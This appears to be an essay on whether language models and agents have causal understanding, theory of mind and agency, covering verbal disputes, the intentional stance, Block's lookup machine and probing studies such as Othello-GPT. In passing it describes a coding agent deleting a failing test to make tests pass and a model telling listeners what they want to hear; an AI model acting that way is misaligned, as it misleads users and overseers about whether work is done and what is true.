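# Causal Understanding, Theory of Mind and Agency in Machines: What Should Count as Having Them

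## What is being asked, and how a denial can rest on a definition

Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists study the attribution of psychological capacities to machines. An attribution is a claim that a system has some capacity or mental state, such as that a dog remembers its old house, a baby wants the bottle, or a chatbot understands a question. Descartes held that no machine could use words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that today's language models appear to challenge this claim. Many people now accept that the models' answers are good but still deny that the models have the capacities such answers would show in a person.

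Three of those capacities cause much of the trouble. Causal understanding is the capacity to tell what makes something happen from what merely goes along with it. A baker uses it when she blames old yeast, rather than a new tin, for a loaf that has not risen. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states to others and to use those states to predict or explain what they do. If you move your flatmate's keys while she is out, you expect her to look for them where she left them. Psychologists test for this kind of expectation with "false-belief tasks". Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to having things happen to you. A man who steps off a kerb to cross the road is acting, but a man who slips off it is not. Free will also requires, roughly, that the man's choice to cross was up to him.

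### How a language model and an agent are made

Most of the current dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a very large neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "The glass fell off the table and", it might put most of its probability on "broke" or "shattered". An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over text from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total.

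Pretraining produces a network that continues text well but is poor at following instructions, so developers train it further. They train it on examples of good conversations, then adjust it towards the replies that human raters prefer. In current systems they also reward it for reaching answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. All of this later training changes the same weights that hold what the network learned in pretraining. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing it as a removable filter over a neutral core.

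An LLM agent runs such a model over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", ordinary program code around the model that controls how it runs. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing program. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model writes a command to run the program, and the harness executes it and adds the error message to the model's next input. The model then writes a change to the code, and the loop continues without needing a person to step in, until the program works or something stops it.

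The model and the agent need to be distinguished because a statement can be true of one and false of the other. For example, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so in that sense it learns nothing from a conversation. But the model normally receives the text of the conversation so far with each new message, and many products also store notes or files outside the model and feed them in later. Lin calls these three kinds of memory parametric, contextual and external. "It has no memory" is therefore false of many products, even though their weights don't learn from use. Abilities can also differ between the model and the agent. GeneGPT, an early system that connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test. Lin reports that models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44 on the same test.

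### The form of a denial

Most denials argue that capacity C requires some further thing D, that the system lacks D, and that the system therefore lacks C. This reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the two premises. It is easy to dispute only the second, since it looks like the factual one, and to accept the first as if it followed from the meaning of the word for C.

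*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines a well-known example. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued that a language model produces text without a model of the reader's state of mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that its apparent comprehension is therefore an illusion. Laid out in steps, the argument is that understanding language requires a history of working out what speakers have in mind, that language models have no such history, and that they therefore do not understand language.

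Bender's claim that language models don't represent what people have in mind can be challenged. A network that has to predict what people write next may come to represent what they want and believe, and training on human preferences plausibly pushes it further that way. A critic who insists this hasn't happened has to show that no such representation exists anywhere in an enormous network. The requirement that a system have a particular training history can also be challenged, since the system might come to represent what a reader has in mind by some other route. Grzankowski and colleagues think that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say with much confidence what is necessary for what. These objections don't refute Bender, but they mean that her conclusion needs a theory of understanding as well as facts about training data.

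In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever call arguments of this form "Games of Lacks" and examine eight of them. ChatGPT supposedly lacks a concept of truth, a grounding for its words, a body, justification for its beliefs, pleasure and displeasure, internal representations, thoughts that are about things in their own right, and wellbeing. They reply to each that either ChatGPT does not lack the thing or the thing was never necessary. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, but one can accept their diagnosis without going nearly that far. An affirmation can rest on a definition just as easily as a denial can. Someone who defines understanding as giving correct answers, and then points to a model's correct answers to show that it understands, also relies on a definition that others reject.

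Sometimes D is left unstated. "It's just autocomplete" describes how the system works and leaves the listener to supply the premise that nothing working that way could reason or understand. Cappelen and Dever point out that, by the same logic, a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy" and argue that it ignores the training that comes after pretraining and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is next-token prediction, but it is also an exercise in logic. Calling it "just" prediction does not settle whether a given model uses logic to solve it.

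The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives even less explanation for its denial. It lists free will and self-awareness among human capacities and, in contrasting us with machines, says that we are self-aware and "Computers are not." The passage names no condition that computers fail to meet, so a reader cannot tell whether a different computer might meet it.

### The student who cheats and the student who freezes

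The word "requires" is also ambiguous between a criterion, which is what having the capacity consists in, and evidence, which only makes having it more or less likely. A student's perfect mark on an arithmetic test is good evidence that she can do arithmetic, but the ability does not consist in the mark, which she could have got by copying the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a tutor who thinks well of a pupil until the pupil scores no better than chance on other instructors' tests. What counts as knowing arithmetic has not changed, but the tutor has more evidence and now has to consider that the pupil cheated or had memorised the questions.

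Confusing what defines a mental state with what merely accompanies it in humans causes real problems when the subject is not human. People typically feel some discomfort when they meet evidence against their beliefs, and this discomfort could be part of what belief is or just a feature of how creatures like us have beliefs. On a fine-grained theory that makes discomfort part of belief, a system without it may have no beliefs, however well it keeps track of the facts. On a coarse-grained theory such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, even a chess computer might have beliefs. No experiment on the chess computer will decide between these theories, because the disagreement is over which human regularities belong in the criterion for belief.

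A student who can do the sums may still freeze in the exam. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability competence and what shows on a given occasion performance. Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as tokens, which might be "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failure more to a limit of perception than to one of thought. Millière and Buckner note that a model can also succeed without competence, because the test questions were in its training data or because a superficial pattern happens to match the right answers.

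Poor performance is evidence that a capacity is missing, and a sufficiently bad pattern of errors is strong evidence. Cappelen and Dever regard this inference as a fallacy, pointing out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up without anyone doubting that they have minds. As a general rule, this goes too far. The strength of the evidence depends on whether something outside the capacity could have interfered, and on what happens when someone removes that obstacle. The student who froze, for example, can try the same sums again at home. People do not always give a machine a second try under better conditions as readily as they give one another.

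### Dropping the word

Two people can agree about the evidence, the obstacles and the inner workings and still argue, and it is then worth checking whether they disagree only about a word. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) opens with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side, facing him. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if going round means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what some expression means.

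He offers a test that does not require a good definition. The parties stop using the contested word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute had substance, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal, and Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right thing to do is to declare it over.

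Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a glass rolled off the kitchen table onto the tiles, and asks why it broke. The model replies that glass is brittle and tiles are hard, and that the glass would probably have survived landing on a thick rug. Mira is impressed. Tom says, "The model does not understand why the glass broke." Under the test, Mira and Tom must now continue the discussion without using "understand", "grasp" or "comprehend".

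Tom may have meant the familiarity of a person who has held a glass, dropped one and swept up the pieces, and Mira may have meant the ability to answer questions of this sort correctly, including the one about the rug. Both accept that the model has this ability and that it has never held anything. Chalmers would separate the two senses with subscripts and say that the model understands₁ why the glass broke, in Mira's sense, but does not understand₂ it, in Tom's. Mira and Tom agree on both points, so they disagree only about which sense the word "understand" should have without a subscript.

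But Tom may have meant something quite different, namely that the model has met countless sentences about falling glasses and is repeating how they usually end. Without the banned word, his claim is that the model will go on giving the usual answer when someone alters the story so that the usual answer is wrong. Say that the glass landed on the tiles intact, and a falling pan hit it a second later. Tom expects the model to blame the fall and Mira expects it to blame the pan. They can try it, with this story and many others like it, and neither of them can win by appeal to a dictionary. (What would have happened on the rug is a counterfactual question, the top rung of the ladder on which the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions.)

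Chalmers adds the condition that settling the remaining disagreement must also settle the original sentence. So before anyone runs the test, Mira can fairly ask Tom whether he would withdraw his denial if the model got the altered stories right. If he would not, the altered stories were never his real objection, and he still needs to tell her what it is.

Chalmers acknowledges a gap in the test. Tom might mean that the model has no conscious experience when it answers. If Mira disagrees and they ban the word "conscious", they have only near-synonyms such as "experience" left, and soon they cannot state their disagreement. Chalmers denies that this would make the disagreement verbal. He thinks that a few concepts, including consciousness and moral obligation, are bedrock, meaning they are too basic to restate in simpler terms. He also allows that a verbal question can matter a great deal when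 a law or contract contains the word. If liability depended on whether a system "understood" a warning, a court would have to decide which sense of the word applied.

Where a real question remains, the answer often still depends on what the capacity requires, and there are four competing views of that. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best predicts and explains its behaviour. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor require internal states with the right content and the right causal role. Others hold that behaviour and internal processing are not enough without a body, a life to sustain or conscious experience. Pluralists would split words like "understanding" and "agency" into several narrower concepts, each with its own test, and accept that a machine may pass some tests and fail others.

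## Judging by what the system does

The basic case for judging a machine by its behaviour is that we already judge one another this way. We never observe another person's thoughts, so we infer what she believes and wants from what she says and does.

Alan Turing made this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, we follow what he called the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He then imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet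 says "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call the machine a simple trick if it could keep giving answers like these.

Grzankowski and colleagues quote a later version from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He argues that if you had exchanged letters with a pen pal all your life, you would not need to meet him to conclude that he had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion just because he turned out to be a machine. This doesn't prove that the pen pal has a mind, but anyone who withdraws the conclusion needs a better reason than his being a machine. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests,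 and much of the debate today is therefore about whether anyone has such a reason.

### Treating a system as rational

Daniel Dennett turned the everyday habit into a procedure, which he called the intentional stance. Suppose you see your neighbour at her front door in the rain, patting her pockets. You start by assuming that she is rational, meaning that she will do what serves her aims given what she believes. You then work out what she ought to believe from where she is and what she has seen. She ought to believe that her keys are not in her pocket, and that her husband is home, because his car is in the drive. You also give her the desires she ought to have in her position, such as getting out of the rain, and predict that she will ring the bell. You keep these attributions if they predict her behaviour better than calculating her movements from physics or working them out from what her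 parts are designed to do. On Dennett's view, once she is predictable in this way across a wide range of situations, there is no further question about whether she *really* has beliefs.

A thermostat shows why the comparison with alternatives matters. Set to 20 degrees, it turns on the heating when the room falls to 18. Saying that it wants the room at 20 and believes the room is at 18 predicts its behaviour correctly, but so does the rule that the switch closes below the set temperature. Dennett made the same point with a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description only predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, which we already knew.

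A user has asked the coding agent from earlier to repair a failing program. If you assume it aims to make the tests pass and believes the date-reading function is at fault, you can predict that it will open that function's file, change it and run the tests again. If it lacks permission to change the file, you can predict that it will look for another route, perhaps by correcting the dates before they reach the function. No rule as short as the thermostat's covers all this. An engineer with the weights could calculate every token in advance, but only by running the model, which amounts to waiting to see what it does. A failed prediction can also be useful. If the agent deletes the failing test, you can conclude that it was aiming for passing tests rather than a working program, and change your predictions for the next job.

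Dennett argued that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires are real, not just a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including how his fingers move when he phones in an order for shares. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. Martians who didn't see this would be missing a fact about the world. In *Real Patterns* (1991) Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. For example, a row of a thousand tiles that alternates between black and white with two mistakes can be described by the rule and the two exceptions, so the pattern is real despite the mistakes. Beliefs and desires summarise behaviour in a similar way, and can still do so when a few actions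 are irrational.

Whether a shorter description of a system exists does not depend on what the observer knows, which also helps with a problem in the procedure. Someone who knows nothing about thermostats might predict them best by talking about what they want, and it would be odd if that person's ignorance gave thermostats beliefs.

### Minds everywhere?

The most common objection to this view is that it attributes minds to too many things. The thermostat and the lectern are easy to exclude, but a chess computer is not, because its opponent plays better by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by trying to follow its program. Dennett accepted this. He also denied that belief begins at any particular point as we give a simple device more senses and more things it can do.

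I think that sounds worse than it is, because "belief" in this sense implies very little. It doesn't imply that the chess computer is surprised by a clever move or minds losing.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a cautious version of this position, which they call "modest inflationism". They treat the widespread habit of describing chatbots in mental terms as evidence about what our mental concepts cover, though this evidence can be overturned. They would allow an attribution where there is a plausible, undemanding account of the state, as there is for belief and desire, but would be much warier with demanding states such as consciousness. One worry is that this makes the attribution trivial, since some definition of "belief" will always fit the system. They answer that a good undemanding account picks out a real kind of mental state that humans share, even if human belief involves more.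 Whether to call the shared part simply "belief" may then be a verbal question, like the one about Mira and Tom's subscripts.

Systems that behave like us for the wrong reasons are a harder problem. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a huge table. If we judge by behaviour alone, we seem committed to saying that this machine has a mind. Some philosophers would not see this as much of a problem. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

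### From an answer to a mind

Cappelen and Dever also start from behaviour, but they treat it as evidence of a mind rather than as what having a mind consists in. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers it, and they consider this as plain as seeing that a robot can walk. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and that anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, they add, and actions have intentions behind them, which involve goals. Anything that picks actions to suit its goals can reason. They conclude that anyone who grants that ChatGPT answered the question has good reason to grant it beliefs, intentions and goals as well.

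Cappelen and Dever argue that we infer knowledge from correct answers whenever we set an exam or go back to a friend who was right about French films. Someone who agrees that the chatbot answered correctly but denies that it knew the answer therefore has to explain why this inference works for people and not for chatbots.

Cappelen and Dever think we can judge whether ChatGPT answers questions before we have a theory of understanding. Many people would say that it only appears to answer, and that we need the theory before we can say more. But to find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we have Mandarin speakers talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on what a language is. Cappelen and Dever add that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, and would put our accuracy well above 99 per cent. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies, is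 the obvious counterexample, but they point out that it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a company vice-president who thought he was typing to a person called the exchange ridiculous after four of ELIZA's sentences.

The 99 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of our practice has been on easy cases such as people, animals and refrigerators. The relevant test is how well we judge things that talk fluently but lack minds, and before language models we had almost none to practise on. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, a 2026 paper, agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy contains human-centred assumptions, but also holds that such assumptions influence people's judgements about chatbots.

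Cappelen and Dever have a better reply to those who imagine mindless systems that behave just like us. They point out that if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him of murder, and the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't change our minds. They are right, but a detective would change her mind if she learned that Jones was a chef who had run in from the kitchen when he heard a scream. Sceptics about language models need a similar explanation of why a system without beliefs would talk as if it had them, and they usually appeal to how the models work.

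### "It only predicts the next token"

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for such an explanation. It has to compete with the explanation in terms of beliefs, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it has to be the better of the two.

The objection that a language model "only predicts the next token" has trouble with both. A neuroscientist can explain why you reached for a glass by describing neurons and muscles, and most people don't conclude that you weren't thirsty. The two explanations describe the same event at different levels. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out belief in a language model therefore has to say why neurons don't rule it out in us. Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is the mistake of inferring a limit on what a model can do from a description of how it works or was trained.

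Facts about a model's design can still matter. Mathematicians can prove that certain networks cannot solve particular problems without changes to their architecture or to how they run, and these proofs explain why. Saying "It's just next-token prediction" does not identify any such problem, so for most capacities we have to study the trained model.

Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the slogan fits whatever the model does, since the model is predicting tokens whether it passes a false-belief task or fails it. The slogan is simpler than talk of beliefs, which is a virtue in an explanation, but the hypothesis that the model can track what other people believe is riskier and more useful, because it implies that the model should succeed on other tasks that call for the same ability. A critic might answer that the slogan also implies something testable, that success will vanish when someone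 rewords the task. But that prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns. The slogan doesn't favor that hypothesis, because a model could predict tokens either by matching superficial patterns or by using a general ability.

Training sometimes does offer a competing explanation for a model's behavior. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, so a model would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences. It can write "my foot hurts" just by matching how people talk. The same explanation works less well when a model finds the fault in a program nobody has seen before, because the model has to get something right about that program.

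### "It breaks when the wording changes"

There is evidence for the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching. Cappelen and Dever describe giving ChatGPT the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. ChatGPT solved it, but when they changed the boat so that everything fitted in at once, it still gave the solution with several crossings. They also discuss an experiment in which a version of GPT-3 produced workable plans for simple block-stacking puzzles about 1 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for humans. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the form of the argument hasn't changed.

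Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures should make us less confident that a model has the capacity, just as the tutor lost confidence in the pupil who did badly on other instructors' tests. But they dispute how much a single failure should lower our confidence, given how people behave.

When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although they know it was Noah. Early language models made the same mistake. Some models also failed a changed version of a familiar riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees his injured son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave that answer even when the riddle had been rewritten so that the mother died. In both cases a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before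 the person or model has checked the details, but we don't conclude from the Moses question that people cannot reason.

The comparison shows that a system can have a capacity and still sometimes fail badly. It doesn't show that the models have the capacity, and it gets weaker as their failures become more frequent or harder to find in people. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a test for having a mind should be one an eight-year-old could pass. That seems fair for minds in general but not for particular abilities, since an eight-year-old who fails every long-division problem has a mind but can't do long division.

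Critics who test models on reworded problems also have to decide how much to change. A model may still remember the original story if only the names are different, but extensive changes may add difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. People also benefit from practice on similar questions, so prior exposure alone doesn't show that a model's success was fake.

### One set of beliefs, or many?

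Even a model that solves every version of a puzzle might not behave as if it had beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models meet the interpretationist's standard and conclude that the question is open.

The definitions quoted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker show what the standard demands. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief, along with your others, were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so we can't infer much from a single action. A man who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. We settle on one interpretation by watching what he does in other situations, which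 works only if his beliefs and desires stay fairly stable while we watch.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a system that only produces text can hardly act. They point out that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments in which models played games such as the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as the responder if it had previously played the proposer. They consider this suggestive of strategy, but not decisive. A player who had learned something from the other role might behave this way, but so might a system whose output shifts with the preceding text.

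Coding agents offer better evidence, since they break a task into parts, write down a plan, follow it and revise it when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless see three complications. The user supplies the agent's goals, sessions start without any memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour reflects pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions, with no clear order of priority among them. The first two are less damaging for an interpretationist, since an employee can want to finish a report because her boss asked for it, and a person with severe amnesia can have beliefs for an afternoon. Many products also now carry notes from one session to another. The third is more damaging because, if competing tendencies produce an agent's behaviour, there may be no single set of goals that explains it.

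Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability across prompts as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever give an example in which an early version of ChatGPT was asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It named a man and gave his time as about five hours and two minutes. When asked immediately afterwards whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered no, which makes it hard to say what it believed about the crossing.

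One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. Today's agent wants to beat you at chess and has no interest in the poetry that yesterday's agent wanted to write. This fits the way agents work through a long task, and an interpretationist can accept it fairly easily. But it means that the question of what ChatGPT believes often has no answer, and it doesn't help with the Channel example, where both answers came in the same conversation.

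Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, which causes its answers to vary. A model that aims to please whoever is asking may tell different people different things without believing all of them. This can be tested, at least in part. The model's answers should change with what the listener seems to want to hear, but not when someone merely reorders the options or changes the names in a story. If those changes affect the answers just as much, the aim to please doesn't explain the variation. Goldstein and Levinstein call for roughly this kind of research, tracking how a model's strategies in games change as experimenters vary the prompt.

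The flatterer reply also creates a problem for anyone who wants to judge by behaviour alone. It separates what a model believes from what it says, and if a system acts mostly by saying things, that leaves little behaviour from which to infer its beliefs.

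## Judging by what happens inside the system

If what a model says can differ from what it believes, it makes sense to examine how it produces its answers. Representationalists think we should have examined this process from the start. They hold that good answers show that a system has a mind only if the right kind of process produces them, so two systems could behave identically even though only one of them believes anything.

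We already apply a similar standard to people. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both. Then you learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are in effect playing each other. Jones's moves are just as good as before, but they no longer give you any reason to think he is good at chess. The story comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which also contains the fullest version of his look-up machine.

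### A machine that looks everything up

Block argues against the claim that being intelligent is simply being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people. He makes the claim as strong as he can before attacking it. He drops Turing's human judge, because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, and requires only the capacity to reply, so that someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still counts as intelligent.

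Block then asks us to consider every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is finite, because there are only so many strings of letters anyone can type in that time. A huge team of programmers finds and records all the conversations in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type your first sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next sentence from it. After your reply, it chooses again from the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour.

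Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything, yet he says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it in advance. Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its replies matters too.

Block's argument excludes only one kind of process, looking things up in a list. He does not require a machine to work as we do, which would be a kind of mechanistic chauvinism. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours, and he thinks it would be absurd to call them unintelligent for that reason. He admits that he cannot say what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, only that list lookup has too little of it.

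### No room for the table

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block estimates that there are around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be possible to refute it.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could converse before its stored conversations ran out. He estimates that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. A store of N bits therefore lasts about log₂(N)/17 seconds. Even a store that filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, a space far smaller than an atom, would last only about 37 seconds.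 If the universe were ten times older, the store would last less than a second longer. Allowing time for signals to cross the store reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, and a device with a radius of a mile and more realistic storage would last less than six seconds.

So if a real machine talks sensibly for an hour, we can be sure that it isn't using Block's method. Shieber (2006) argued that a Turing test can therefore reveal whether a system meets an extra condition on its inner workings, provided we accept overwhelming statistical evidence in place of logical proof. Block reports a related response from Dennett, who was willing to define intelligence as the capacity for sensible replies, so long as the system avoids this kind of explosion in the number of cases it must search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on internal processing.

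I think Block is right that intelligence doesn't consist in sensible conversation, but Shieber is right that a long enough stretch of it is very good evidence that something more than a list is producing the replies.

Language models aren't lists. Millière and Buckner note that they memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they also produce text that isn't in their training data. Many processes are possible between a list and a mind, and a single network can change from one to another. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned clock arithmetic, where five hours after nine is two. It first memorised particular sums. With more training, it came to treat the numbers as points on a circle and to add by moving round it. Both methods give the same answers to the practice sums. New sums would show that something had changed, but the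 researchers had to examine the computation to find out what the new method was.

### What makes an inner state a representation

When a network processes a sentence, its units take on temporary values called activations. Engineers often call any pattern of activations that correlates with something a "representation" of it. Philosophers usually require more than correlation. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that many theories share, and add that a representation must be capable of being wrong.

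A car's fuel gauge illustrates all three. The needle carries information about how much fuel is in the tank. The driver uses that information, which she couldn't do if the gauge were hidden behind the dashboard. And the needle can be wrong, for instance if it sticks at full.

Error is the hardest feature of representation to explain. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires when a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. If the cell represents whatever makes it fire, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. To say that the frog made a mistake about the bee, we have to say the cell is *supposed* to respond to flies. Many philosophers explain this by the cell's evolutionary history, since responding to flies helped the frog's ancestors survive. Training can play a similar role in a neural network, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights to produce states that help with the task.

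Grammar provides a simple test for each of the three. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model makes "are" more probable than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. One hypothesis is that the model represents the subject as plural.

To test whether a model's activations carry a piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, researchers train a small, separate classifier called a probe. They run many sentences through the model, record its activations at some layer, and train the probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones using only those activations. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry that information.

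A probe might find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful probe could even compute the answer from other information in the activations. Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased the information about grammatical number and found that the model got worse at making verbs agree. Researchers can also edit the information instead of erasing it. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing the internal state for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" the more probable word, that is good evidence that the model uses that state.

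Suppose the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". It may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented it correctly and gone wrong later. If the probe reads the state as plural, researchers can change only that state to singular. If the model then writes "is", its mistake probably came from a false representation. This test still relies on an account of what the state is supposed to do, namely that training selected it for tracking the subject's number. That is plausible because tracking the number helps to predict verbs.

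None of this yet shows that a model represents keys or cabinets, since grammatical number is a property of sentences. Training a model to predict text may not select for internal states that track the world rather than the text. Millière and Mollo have argued elsewhere that later training can select for such states, because human raters prefer factually correct answers.

### A board game seen only as a list of moves

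A representation of the world is much easier to look for when the world is small. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so you can't tell its current colour from the move that placed it.

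Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and learned to predict the next one. It wasn't given the rules or pictures of the board, and nothing in its training rewarded winning. Its top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent afterwards. To check that it wasn't just remembering games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

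They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. Even a random network preserves some information about the moves, so if the probe had been computing the board itself, it should have done much better on the random network than it did.

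Li and colleagues had little success with linear probes, the simplest kind, which can only add up activations with different weights. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could recover the board state from the same network, so the information was more accessible than the first experiments had suggested.

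The interventions are the most impressive part. The researchers chose a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black instead of white. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly restore the original colour from information they had not changed. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have memorised from past games.

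The result doesn't seem to be limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and concluded that they too learned the layout of the board. The models' internal features were also very similar to one another.

Millière and Buckner report studies from 2024 which suggest that Othello-GPT works out the board using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single, consistent procedure. The heuristics are many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. One such rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc at the end of a certain row, the disc beside it has probably changed colour.

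Othello-GPT still has a world model if the term means an internal representation that preserves the structure of a domain and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. The interventions show that the network's moves depend on its internal record of the board, and the evidence of local rules doesn't change that. But some people also require a world model to be consistent throughout, and Othello-GPT's representation probably isn't.

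The difference can affect behaviour. Suppose two people walk to the station every day. One has a good mental map of the town, while the other knows only to turn left at the bakery and right at the church. They would look the same on a normal morning, but if the council closed the road by the church, only the first would be sure to find another way. Similarly, a network that relies on local rules should be more likely to fail in positions where those rules conflict, and researchers can look for such positions.

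A stricter definition would require the network to plan with its model by trying out moves internally before choosing one. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. That isn't surprising, since the researchers trained it only to predict legal moves. We can infer little from this lack of evidence about systems trained to win games or finish tasks.

### From the board to ordinary language

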